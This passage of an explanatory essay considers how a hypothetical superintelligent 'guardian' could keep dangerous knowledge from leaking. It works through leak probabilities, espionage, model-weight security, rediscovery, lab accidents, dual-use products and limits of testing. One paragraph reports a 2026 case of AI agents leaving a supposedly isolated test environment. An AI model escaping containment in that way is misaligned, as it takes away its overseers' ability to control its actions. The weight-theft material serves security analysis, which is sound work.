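Tacit knowledge would protect a guardian's secrets better than most, since its factories would have no staff for a rival to hire or question. Copiers would have to develop the skill themselves, as Afrigen did, but in hiding. This would be a serious obstacle to anyone making the strong material, but would matter much less for a discovery that somebody could use at a computer.

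### How small the risk would have to be

Hardly any single product need leak for the guardian to have a problem, because it would be releasing so many for so long. Suppose it releases 200 products at the start, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of someone decoding it. That is far safer than anything in Mansfield's survey. Over 50 years there are 200 × 50 = 10,000 chances for a leak, and the probability of getting through all of them is

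0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

At least one leak is therefore more than 99.99 per cent likely, and on average people would decode about ten of the products. Releasing four products a year instead of all 200 at once would hardly help, since the chance of at least one leak would still be above 99 per cent. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the yearly chance p for each product has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.01

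which gives a p of about one in a million. This covers decoding alone, without theft or independent discovery.

The calculation assumes that decoding one product has no effect on the chance of decoding another, but the products would probably share methods. In the extreme case, where the same technique would decode either all 200 products or none, the chance of any leak over 50 years falls to about 5 per cent, but a leak would expose the science behind all of them. The average number of decoded products is still about ten.

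The one-in-a-million target does not require the products' risks to be independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so 10,000 products with a one-in-a-million chance each carry a total risk of at most 1 per cent. This holds only if the chances stay that low. If they started at one in a million and doubled every decade as outsiders' tools improved, the total would be about 6 per cent.

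Even a superintelligence would find it hard to know that it had met such a target. A 2 per cent chance that the guardian had overlooked some general way of decoding its products would alone put the total above 1 per cent.

Not every leak would be dangerous, though. Someone who worked out how to make the strong material for bridges might learn nothing that helps with a weapon. If only one decoded product in a hundred revealed something dangerous, the guardian could accept a yearly chance of about one in 10,000 that any given product is decoded and still keep the risk of a dangerous leak near 1 per cent. It could also release fewer products from the worst fields. With ten products instead of 200, the yearly limit for each would be one in 50,000. The guardian would have most reason to be strict about a drug whose structure reveals the dangerous biology. It might give people the drug's effect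 without the drug itself, even though a tablet would be much more convenient.

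## Could the knowledge get out in other ways?

Dangerous knowledge could get out even if the guardian released nothing. Someone with access could steal it, or an outside researcher could make the same discovery. An experiment could also go wrong and let the danger itself escape.

### What Klaus Fuchs gave away

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944 with the British team, described the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. He explained implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates, and supplied a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions. According to a Nuclear Museum profile, decoded Soviet cables exposed him only in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

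Most estimates of the time he saved are modest. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a range of six months to two years. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, quoted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), put the saving from all the spies at one or two years at most. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of a book by the historian David Holloway, gives a larger estimate, suggesting that without espionage the bomb might have come in 1951 or 1952. A CIA history recounts that in October 1946 American analysts predicted it would arrive between 1950 and 1953.

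The Soviet Union was slow to use the atomic secrets it stole. A British report showing that an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the scientific work, could not tell his colleagues about the spies, so he suggested promising ideas at seminars and let them do the research again.

The Soviet Union also had very little uranium. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway says a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town in 1945. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, about as much time as some people think the spies saved. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way.

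Stolen knowledge would have been worth far more if a bomb could be made from glass and metal, as Bostrom imagines. A guardian would have most reason to restrict fields where weapons are that easy to make, so the modest estimates of Fuchs's effect probably understate how much a spy could undermine it.

### Guarding an AI's weights

Much of the guardian's knowledge would be in its weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copied the weights and had powerful enough computers could run the model. AI companies already face a smaller version of this problem.

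*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 5 is for an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with $1 billion and a state's help, but RAND says only that this level could "plausibly" stop most such attempts.

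The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, though a successful thief would have good reason to hide the theft. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) calls protecting weights from the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make weaker attackers more dangerous too.

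People can also gain access to a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. Anthropic had described the model as too dangerous to release. One member's job at an outside contractor helped the group get in.

Ideas are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on guarded servers, but someone could give away the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most language models, in an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consulted 20 specialists about protecting the techniques behind AI models and listed 44 methods of attack. The specialists worried most about people, including employees who talk too much.

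Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, as their main remedy, dividing the knowledge into compartments so that no employee has all of it. At the highest level, nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site and accept limits on travel.

### A guardian without staff

A guardian would have no employees to bribe, seduce or overhear. It could also keep its research in a few guarded places, since it would not need to send documents to colleagues' laptops. These are advantages over Los Alamos, but some insiders would remain.

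Some of the remaining insiders would be other AI systems. To do the research of a whole field, the guardian would probably run many copies of itself or many simpler assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's internal AI tools can already reveal restricted information to unauthorized employees. Any copy of the guardian that knew the theory of the antiviral and answered doctors' questions about it would pose the same risk. A designer also can't assume that AI systems will stay contained. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI left a supposedly isolated test in July 2026. Every copy and assistant, as well as the guardian itself, would have to be aligned and remain so as it changed.

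The guardian's builders would also be insiders. They might keep an early version that contained no knowledge of the restricted fields but could repeat the research for whoever stole it. If people had the right to inspect the guardian's work, they would also learn things worth stealing.

Removing the staff would therefore leave far fewer potential traitors, but each might have access to much more than Fuchs did. One precaution would be to keep the guardian's weights at only a few sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this for powerful AI generally, with security that another party can check. From its first day, the guardian would need protection against the most capable states, which the paper warns could take many years to build.

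### Somebody else finds it

Guards do not stop an outsider from making the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientists make most discoveries more than once, or would if the first announcement did not stop other scientists' work. Of the 264 cases of independent discovery that he and Elinor Barber had studied, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 17 had four. In 2026, two AI companies separately found the same cryptographic weaknesses.

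This pattern held even for geniuses. Merton found at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that other scientists also made, though it took about 30 scientists to match them.

Merton's collection cannot show what share of all discoveries are repeated, because he collected only repeated ones. The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that the numbers look much like the result of chance. Suppose a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. The share of apples for which exactly k people reach is about

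e⁻¹ / k!

This gives 184 apples with two pickers, 61 with three and 15 with four, which is close to Merton's counts. Another 368 have none. If discovery works like this, a given result has about a 63 per cent chance of being found in a period when, on average, one team would find it.

Now suppose a ban is thorough enough to cut that average from 1 to 0.1. The chance that anybody finds a particular dangerous result falls to 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. But if the field contains 20 such results, the chance that somebody finds at least one is

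1 − e^(−20 × 0.1) ≈ 86 per cent

To bring it down to 1 per cent, the guardian would have to make each discovery about 2,000 times rarer than in open science.

Many discoveries are out of reach until someone has made several earlier ones, and this is the guardian's best protection against rediscovery. If it were decades ahead and published none of the earlier discoveries, outsiders would have to make them all themselves. The protection would be weaker where those discoveries lay in fields that were still open.

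The history of the atomic bomb has an example. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb needed kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. They built on a paper about chain reactions that Peierls had published after wondering whether he should. According to Holloway, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton started from the same paper and estimated 10 kilograms in 1941, before any spy's report had reached them.

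People can also find a dangerous result while looking for something else. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons and expected to find elements close to it in weight. In December 1938 they found barium, a much lighter element, which meant that the uranium nucleus had split. A ban on research into atomic weapons would not have covered their work. Australian scientists were trying to develop an infectious contraceptive to control mice when they found that adding a single mouse gene to the mousepox virus made it kill even some vaccinated animals, a result they reported in 2001.

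A guardian would therefore have to police the neighbouring fields from which people could reach a forbidden result. Closing them all would stop a lot of useful research, and each would have neighbours of its own. The guardian would do better to leave most of them open, read the work as it progressed, and intervene when a team came close to the result.

Intervening also has a drawback, because the team learns from it that there is something to find. In 1942 Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. A guardian could make its interventions less revealing by setting the boundaries early and closing some harmless areas of research too, but people would then lose that harmless research.

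### Accidents

An accident could release something dangerous before any outsider understood it, and people who obtained a sample could then study it. Laboratories have had many accidents with known germs:

- In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, became the last person known to have died of the disease. Experts still disagree about how the virus reached her.
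- In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat for more than a decade.
- In 2004 researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS, apparently from virus that a colleague had tried to inactivate. One researcher's mother caught it and died.
- In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease reached English farms from a laboratory site at Pirbright, probably through leaking drains.

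With no human staff, the guardian would avoid accidents like the one in Beijing, where workers carried the infection home. Pathogens could still escape through its laboratories' drains and air filters. It could put the most dangerous experiments on a remote island, or perhaps off the Earth, but distance does not help when the designer has misjudged how large an accident could be.

That was the trouble with Castle Bravo, the bomb test that far exceeded its expected yield. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when a neutron strikes it. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to be almost inert. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 as well:

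⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The reaction produces tritium (³H) and leaves a neutron free to react further. The additional tritium fused and released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

A guardian could replace many dangerous tests with computer simulations. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, and it maintains its warheads with the help of simulations and smaller experiments. But its scientists can compare their simulations with records of more than a thousand earlier tests, and the warheads are close to designs known to work. A guardian exploring a new field would have no such records to check its simulations against.

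A simulation of Castle Bravo that left out the lithium-7 reaction would have predicted the same low yield as the designers did. To find the mistake, somebody had to measure what fast neutrons do to lithium-7, which can be done in a laboratory without exploding a hydrogen bomb. A careful guardian could likewise use small, safe measurements to check each part of a simulation before relying on the whole. This is harder in biology, because a virus may behave quite differently in a living body than in a dish of cells.

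Only the dangerous experiment itself could settle some questions. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because they could not safely test it. They correctly concluded that it could not. A guardian facing such a question would also have to trust its calculations or give up the experiment.

Simulation also replaces some of the risk of accidents with a risk of theft. If a program accurately predicts how an engineered virus would spread, a thief who copied it could use it to design such a virus.

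### One store or many?

The best argument for keeping all the dangerous knowledge in one place is that every additional holder is another chance for it to escape. If 50 laboratories know the same secret, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting it out, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

Even if none of the holders were careless or malicious, the secret would get out if one scientist among them published it because they sincerely thought it would make the world safer. In 2016 Bostrom and two colleagues described this kind of problem as the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member who most overestimates the benefits of acting decides for everyone.

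On the other hand, a thief who broke into a single store of knowledge could take everything at once, and nobody outside it would know enough to respond. Scientists who each understand part of a field may leak small things fairly often, but they can also recognise a new virus and start work on a treatment. A guardian could do this much better, as long as it was working. If the thief had disabled it or stolen a copy, the public would have no experts to turn to.

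The calculation for the 50 laboratories assumes that each one knows the whole secret. If each knew only a part, a single leak would do much less harm. In 1979 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, published a way to divide a secret into five shares so that any three reconstruct it, while one or two reveal nothing. If a thief has a 10 per cent chance of getting each share, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three is

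10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

A guardian could store its records like this and give each copy of itself only one part of a field. That is probably safer than a single undivided store or many laboratories that all know the same things. But the guardian would still have to bring the parts together to use them. For instance, a copy checking whether two harmless products could be combined into a weapon would need more than one part, and that copy would be the one most worth stealing.

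## Could released products be turned into weapons?

Keeping the research secret gives no protection against someone who can do harm with a product without modifying it. The hijackers of September 2001 could not have designed an airliner, but they had learned to steer one. A guardian that releases a machine has to tell people how to operate it, and that may be all they need to know to use it as a weapon.

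### Denatured fuel

The planners of 1946 faced this problem because the authority they proposed would have leased reactor fuel around the world, and the uranium-235 and plutonium in that fuel can also be used in bombs. They hoped to solve it by denaturing the fuel, which means mixing in another isotope of the same element (a form with a different atomic weight). Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemical processes cannot remove the additive. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that no known method could make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the additive, which would take complicated plants and considerable skill. It acknowledged that new methods might change this.

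The public took more comfort from denaturing than the consultants had intended. Twelve days after the plan came out, the State Department (1946) issued a clarification from twelve scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, including Robert Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had helped to write the plan. The scientists said that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, and that some denatured material would still make a bomb, though a much less effective one. They said a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but that it would be unwise to count on even one year if such a plant might already exist.

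The scientists blamed the misunderstanding on secrecy, because the government could not publish the technical facts. People who received a guardian's products would have the same difficulty, since they would be told that a product was safe but not given the facts that showed how safe it was.

The 1946 claim has held up much better for uranium than for plutonium. The low-enriched uranium in the Kazakh fuel bank is in effect denatured, because a country would have to enrich it further to make a bomb. Power reactors produce reactor-grade plutonium, which already contains a lot of unwanted isotopes. But in 1962 the United States tested a bomb made with such plutonium from Britain, a fact it declassified in 1977. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* calls the test successful and gives the yield only as less than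 20 kilotons.

The Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concludes that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can make a nuclear weapon. The only realistic exception is nearly pure plutonium-238. The unwanted isotopes make a weapon harder to design and handle, and every state that had built plutonium bombs by then had preferred purer material. But the department thought even a group without advanced technology could overcome these difficulties.

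Some specialists are not convinced. Jones (2013) remarks that the 1962 test has caused some of the greatest controversy, though it might seem to settle the matter. The term "reactor-grade" had a looser meaning in 1962, so the plutonium tested may have been purer than what modern power reactors produce. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi considers heavily irradiated reactor plutonium "effectively demilitarized" because it is unsuitable for weapons of military quality. A guardian would need a stricter standard, since a terrorist might accept an unreliable bomb.

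A similar dispute has opened over uranium. Several new reactor designs use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 per cent uranium-235, more than ordinary reactor fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) summarises an article arguing that, contrary to a widely held assumption, people could use HALEU directly in weapons. The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied with a critical open letter. Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, wrote that the US nuclear security agency was finalising plans to commission an independent study. Meanwhile, the government has kept distributing the fuel. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports a third round of allocations in July 2026,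 for a Mars mission and a small reactor for the US Air Force.

### The CIRUS reactor

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, CIRUS, as part of an aid programme. The *Agreement on the Canada-India Colombo Plan Atomic Reactor Project* (1956) restricted the reactor to peaceful purposes and allowed the fuel to come from either country. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run, in return for a similar promise of peaceful use. The reactor started up in July 1960. India kept the records and did its own inspections, though Canada could ask for a joint audit of the fuel.

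There were several warnings. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Canada discovered in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes a "blackout" of statistics on plutonium production that began in about 1970. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, then told India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. American officials added that nobody could tell a "peaceful" nuclear explosion from a weapons test. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, India replied that it had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

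On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable sent that day, Schneider (1974) recalled a Canadian opinion from 1972 that India could pass off the material for a first device as scrap or processing losses. Schneider also reviewed India's public statements about its nuclear policy and found "no dissimulation"; India had never accepted the American interpretation of "peaceful".

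Canada cut off its nuclear aid, but it could not take back the reactor, which ran until 2010.

India needed more than the CIRUS reactor to build a bomb. Canada had also trained Indian staff, and India had able physicists and built its own plant for extracting plutonium. But the reactor supplied the bomb material, which a country with that much expertise would have found hardest to get. Even a guardian that withheld all knowledge of a field could repeat Canada's mistake if its product supplied the one thing a capable group still lacked.

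### Steering asteroids

The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, made a similar argument about protection against asteroids. They put the chance of an impact that would disrupt civilization in the next century at one in a few thousand. Equipment that could push such an asteroid off course could also push a harmless one towards Earth, though this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. They thought misuse was probably much more likely than a natural impact. They recommended surveying the asteroids straight away and leaving deflection until somebody found one on a collision course, since there would probably be decades of warning.

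Others think this danger is small. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, points out in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that a defender can push an asteroid in almost any direction, while an attacker has to hit one small target. The asteroid would also take months to arrive, in plain sight, and other countries could push it off course. Anyone able to build such a weapon would have cheaper ways to kill as many people. But Founders Pledge expects the danger to grow if people settle other planets.

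These are good reasons to doubt that a government would choose this weapon. They apply less to the people Sagan and Ostro had in mind, such as Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive. In any case, a guardian could avoid the dilemma by keeping the deflector and using it on everyone's behalf, so that people would benefit from it without controlling it.

### What makes a product easy to repurpose

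Generality and energy are two of the five traits that most affect whether a product could be turned into a weapon. A research reactor is general because it produces neutrons, which its owner can use to make either medical isotopes or plutonium. A product that can store, release or direct a lot of energy, such as an asteroid deflector, could do damage without much help.

A product that can copy itself, such as a contagious virus, is dangerous even in tiny amounts, whereas the consultants of 1946 could ignore quantities of plutonium too small for a bomb. For products that do not copy themselves, the scale of supply matters because it determines how much one person can collect and how many people could misuse it. The last trait is how easily the product can be altered, which the consultants also considered in defining a dangerous plant.

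| Trait | Antiviral tablet | Strong material | Desktop fabricator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Low: it only blocks viruses | Medium: people can shape it into parts for many machines | Very high: it makes almost any small object |
| Energy | Very low | Low, though it could improve powerful machines | Low in itself, but it could make things that release much more |
| Ability to copy itself | None | None | High, if it can make all its own parts |
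| Scale of supply | Very high: billions of tablets | High: thousands of tonnes | High, with one on every desk |
| Ease of alteration | Low: a changed molecule may do nothing | Medium: owners can cut and join it but not change its structure | High: the owner only needs a new design |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a single trait can be enough. A virus has hardly any energy, for example.

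The tablet is the safest of these products, but a group that had the drug would have less to fear from releasing a virus itself. This advantage largely disappears if everyone else has the drug too, so the guardian would do better to supply it to the whole world at once than to one country at a time.

The material is harmless in a bridge, but governments already restrict exports of some strong alloys and carbon fibres because they are useful in missiles and uranium centrifuges. A much stronger material would presumably be even more useful for these purposes. The fabricator is by far the most dangerous of the three products. It scores high on every trait except energy, and its owner could make up for that by choosing what to build.

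### Safeguards and how they fail

A guardian could release products with a narrow function. Instead of the fabricator, it could supply one machine that makes shoes and another that makes spectacles. As with an approved catalogue, owners would lose most of the fabricator's value. A narrow product can still be dangerous if someone can use its one function to harm people, as with an anaesthetic.

Another option is to keep the machine general but build limits into it, as Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing, proposed for assemblers. Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes, but they recognise the notes by a standard pattern that weapons lack. A fabricator would have to recognise a weapon it had never seen, even if the owner ordered the parts separately or from several machines. An owner might also remove the limit, as a country with a separation plant could remove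 a denaturant.

Leasing a product gives the guardian the right to take it back, but that right is useful only if the guardian can find and collect it. A lease would hardly have helped Canada recover a reactor from a sovereign country. A guardian with worldwide power could collect almost any product it could locate.

The guardian could also meter what people use to detect stockpiling. But meters have a margin of error, and people can divert material within that margin without being noticed, as the Canadians feared with processing losses. If the world used a million tonnes of the strong material a year and the records were accurate to 1 per cent, up to 10,000 tonnes could go missing each year without anyone being sure.

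Recalling a product fails if people have already used it up, hidden it or copied it, or if the harm happens faster than the guardian can respond. A switch that let the guardian turn off every fabricator remotely would be much quicker than collecting them, but anyone who stole control of it could turn off all the fabricators that hospitals depended on.

Using several safeguards together is safer than relying on one, but multiplying their failure rates overstates the benefit. If a built-in limit and a meter each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, both would fail together once in a million. With a fabricator, the failures would not be independent, because an owner who got past the limit could use the machine to make a false meter.

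### Harmless products that are dangerous together

Even if every product were safe alone, two of them might be dangerous together. In Sagan and Ostro's argument, for example, a catalogue of asteroids would make a deflector more dangerous. Astronomers in 1994 knew of about 100 large asteroids that crossed Earth's orbit, and only about one a century would pass close enough for someone to steer it into the planet. With a nearly complete catalogue of some 2,000, finding a suitable one might take only a few years. Sagan and Ostro still supported making the catalogue, which exists to protect people.

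A guardian that had released 200 products would have to consider

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs

and

200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 triples

The next product would add 200 pairs and 19,900 triples. People could also combine the guardian's products with ordinary ones. If there were 10,000 relevant kinds of ordinary goods, that would add two million pairs.

A committee of human experts could not review this many combinations, but a superintelligence could. If each triple took one second, a single copy of the guardian could review them all in about 15 days, and a thousand copies could do it in 22 minutes. The guardian could also pass quickly over most combinations of inert products.

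Accuracy is a harder problem. Suppose one triple in 100,000 is dangerous, which makes about 13 in all, and the guardian recognises each with a probability of 99 per cent. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12 per cent

Suppose the guardian also raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the harmless triples. That makes about 13,000 false alarms, and since each involves three products, the average product would appear in nearly 200 of them. If one alarm were enough to block a product, the guardian would release almost nothing. It could require stronger evidence before blocking anything, but it would then miss more of the dangerous triples. To release a useful number of products safely, it would need to be far more than 99 per cent accurate both at detecting dangerous triples and at clearing harmless ones.

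A superhuman screener might be that accurate about chemistry or mechanics. It would have more trouble predicting what people would do, because each triple stands for many possible uses, in different quantities and after different alterations. Doctors have found uses for drugs that the makers did not expect, and billions of people would be experimenting with the guardian's products. The screener would also need to know about everything else those people owned.

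Engineers are already considering AI for a simpler version of this job. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design* announces a discussion of how AI might help judge, before a reactor is built, whether its design would make it easier to spread nuclear weapons. The announcement also mentions the risks of relying on AI for this.

A guardian could reduce its burden by watching how people used each product before releasing another. This would delay cures, and the guardian would catch a dangerous combination only if the first attempts were small or clumsy.

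### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can reveal that a product is dangerous, much as the missing papers on fission alerted Flerov in 1942. When the Department of Energy answered questions about the 1962 test, it withheld the exact yield and the quantity of plutonium. It explained that the information would help "certain proliferants", which confirmed that the figures were worth having.

The strength of the signal depends on how often the guardian refuses harmless things. Suppose one proposed product in 1,000 is dangerous, and the guardian refuses all of those and 1 per cent of the rest for ordinary reasons such as side effects. The probability that a refused product is dangerous is then

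0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9 per cent

That is about 90 times the probability before the refusal. If the guardian also refused 20 per cent of the harmless products to hide the few dangerous ones, the figure would fall to about 0.5 per cent, but people would go without those harmless products.

An easier precaution would be to set the rules early and refuse whole classes of product, as with closed areas of research. The guardian could also avoid mentioning products that nobody had asked for. It would still have to watch for people who sent many slightly different requests to find out exactly what it would refuse.

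Someone who learned that the guardian had refused to release a certain drug would know the drug was dangerous, but would still have to do the forbidden research to learn how to make or misuse it. Knowing that a product is dangerous is much more useful when people already have it. If the guardian released a new solvent and recalled a common battery a month later, people would suspect that the two were dangerous together, and some of them would own both. The guardian could lie about why it recalled the battery, but people who caught the lie would have less reason to believe its next safety warning.

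## How can people test a product whose workings are hidden?

People who doubted the guardian's safety warnings could test its products themselves. They could use what engineers call black-box testing, which means judging a product only by what it does, without seeing how it works. This is a good way to find common faults, but it is much worse at finding rare ones, and a clever enough designer can hide a fault from it completely.

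### Drugs that nobody can explain

Medicine already relies on tests of drugs whose workings are unknown. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug without a known mechanism of action, the biological interaction through which it works, if trials show that the drug is safe and has some benefit. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, which treats type 2 diabetes through a mechanism that is still unclear.

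Drugs whose workings are unknown may be rarer than people often suppose. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, quote earlier estimates that 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known primary target and that up to 18 per cent lack a well-defined mechanism. A primary target is the molecule in the body through which a drug has its main effect. The researchers took 78 approved drugs with no listed target and compared their structures with those of molecules known to bind to more than 2,500 possible targets. They then searched the literature and found that, for most of the drugs, someone had already reported a sensible target that was missing from the databases. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs, about 1 per cent, still had no known target.

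Laboratory tests also showed that an accepted explanation was wrong. Pharmacologists believed that benzquinamide, a nausea drug, worked through histamine and muscarinic receptors. It had no substantial effect on either, but it bound to dopamine receptors, which are an accepted target for nausea drugs.

A newer paper, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, gives a higher figure, listing 49 of the 583 new drugs the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 (about 8 per cent) as having unclear mechanisms. The two figures measure different things, because scientists can know which protein a drug binds to without knowing why this helps the patient.

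The guardian's antiviral could therefore pass through the present system. But anyone may investigate metformin, and doctors benefit from whatever they learn.

Knowing the mechanism behind a drug interaction helps doctors predict others. An enzyme in the liver breaks down the antihistamine terfenadine. Around 1990, doctors noticed that patients who also took the antifungal drug ketoconazole could develop dangerous heart rhythms. Ketoconazole blocks the enzyme, so terfenadine builds up in the blood. Once researchers understood this, they could warn against combining terfenadine with other drugs that block the enzyme before those combinations injured anyone.

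Knowing how a product works can also show which people are at risk. The malaria drug primaquine destroys red blood cells in some patients, and in 1956 researchers traced this to an inherited shortage of an enzyme called G6PD. Doctors could then test for the shortage before prescribing the drug. A trial in a country where few people have the shortage might have missed the harm.

A guardian could publish a list of drug interactions and people at risk without giving the reasons, and outsiders could check part of it. According to *The Missing Enzymes*, companies routinely test new drug candidates against a wide range of human receptors, enzymes and other targets, though the choice of targets varies a lot because regulators have set no clear requirements. An independent laboratory could test the antiviral this way for effects on, say, the proteins that control the heartbeat. The guardian might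 allow this but forbid tests against viral proteins, because those tests would show how the drug stops an infection. That compromise would fail if the antiviral worked by blocking a human protein that viruses need, as one HIV drug does.

### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it. The chance that a trial of n people includes no case of the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: if no harm appears in n people, the upper limit on its rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is about

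3 / n

A trial of 30,000 people is large for medicine. If it finds no cases of some serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. Among 8 billion users, that would be 800,000 cases. The true number might be zero, but the trial can't show this. To bring the upper limit down to 800 cases, the testers would need a trial of 30 million people that also found no cases.

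Even these limits assume that the people in the trial resemble the later users. If only 300 of the 30,000 were pregnant, the limit for pregnant women would be 1 in 100. The harm also has to appear before the trial ends, and doctors have to recognise it. They would notice a very unusual new illness after one or two cases, but they could detect a slight increase in heart attacks only by comparing the users with a large group who had not taken the drug.

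Releasing the drug in stages would greatly reduce the danger. The guardian could give it to 30,000 people, then 3 million, then 300 million and finally everyone, and stop if the harm appears.

| People who have taken it without harm | Upper limit on the rate | Most cases to expect in the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 among 3 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 300 among 300 million |
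| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | About 80 among 8 billion |

Testing this way would delay the product's release. If the harm took five years to appear, the three trial stages would last 15 years, and people would keep dying of viral infections in the meantime. The guardian's theory might show that the wait was unnecessary, but people without the theory would have to trust the guardian about this.

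### Machines that must almost never fail

The same arithmetic applies to devices. If 1,000 of the guardian's implants worked for a year without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 a year, or 3 million failures a year among a billion users.

Aircraft designers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli added that the cost of such systems rarely allowed testers more than ten copies.

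Finding and fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first and on less than 0.1 per cent after programmers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard. The later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running time.

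Engineers sometimes have several teams write separate programs for the same task and use the majority answer. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million inputs, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli conclude that testers would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Backup systems from one guardian would probably be even more likely to share mistakes.

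Testing is more useful for software that makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program makes one decision a day in normal use and testers can run ten a second, the expected time to test it to the same standard is about 1.3 years. An implant that chose a patient's dose once a day might be testable this way, as long as its choices did not depend on a long history. Running the software faster would not speed up the aging of the implant's battery and valves.

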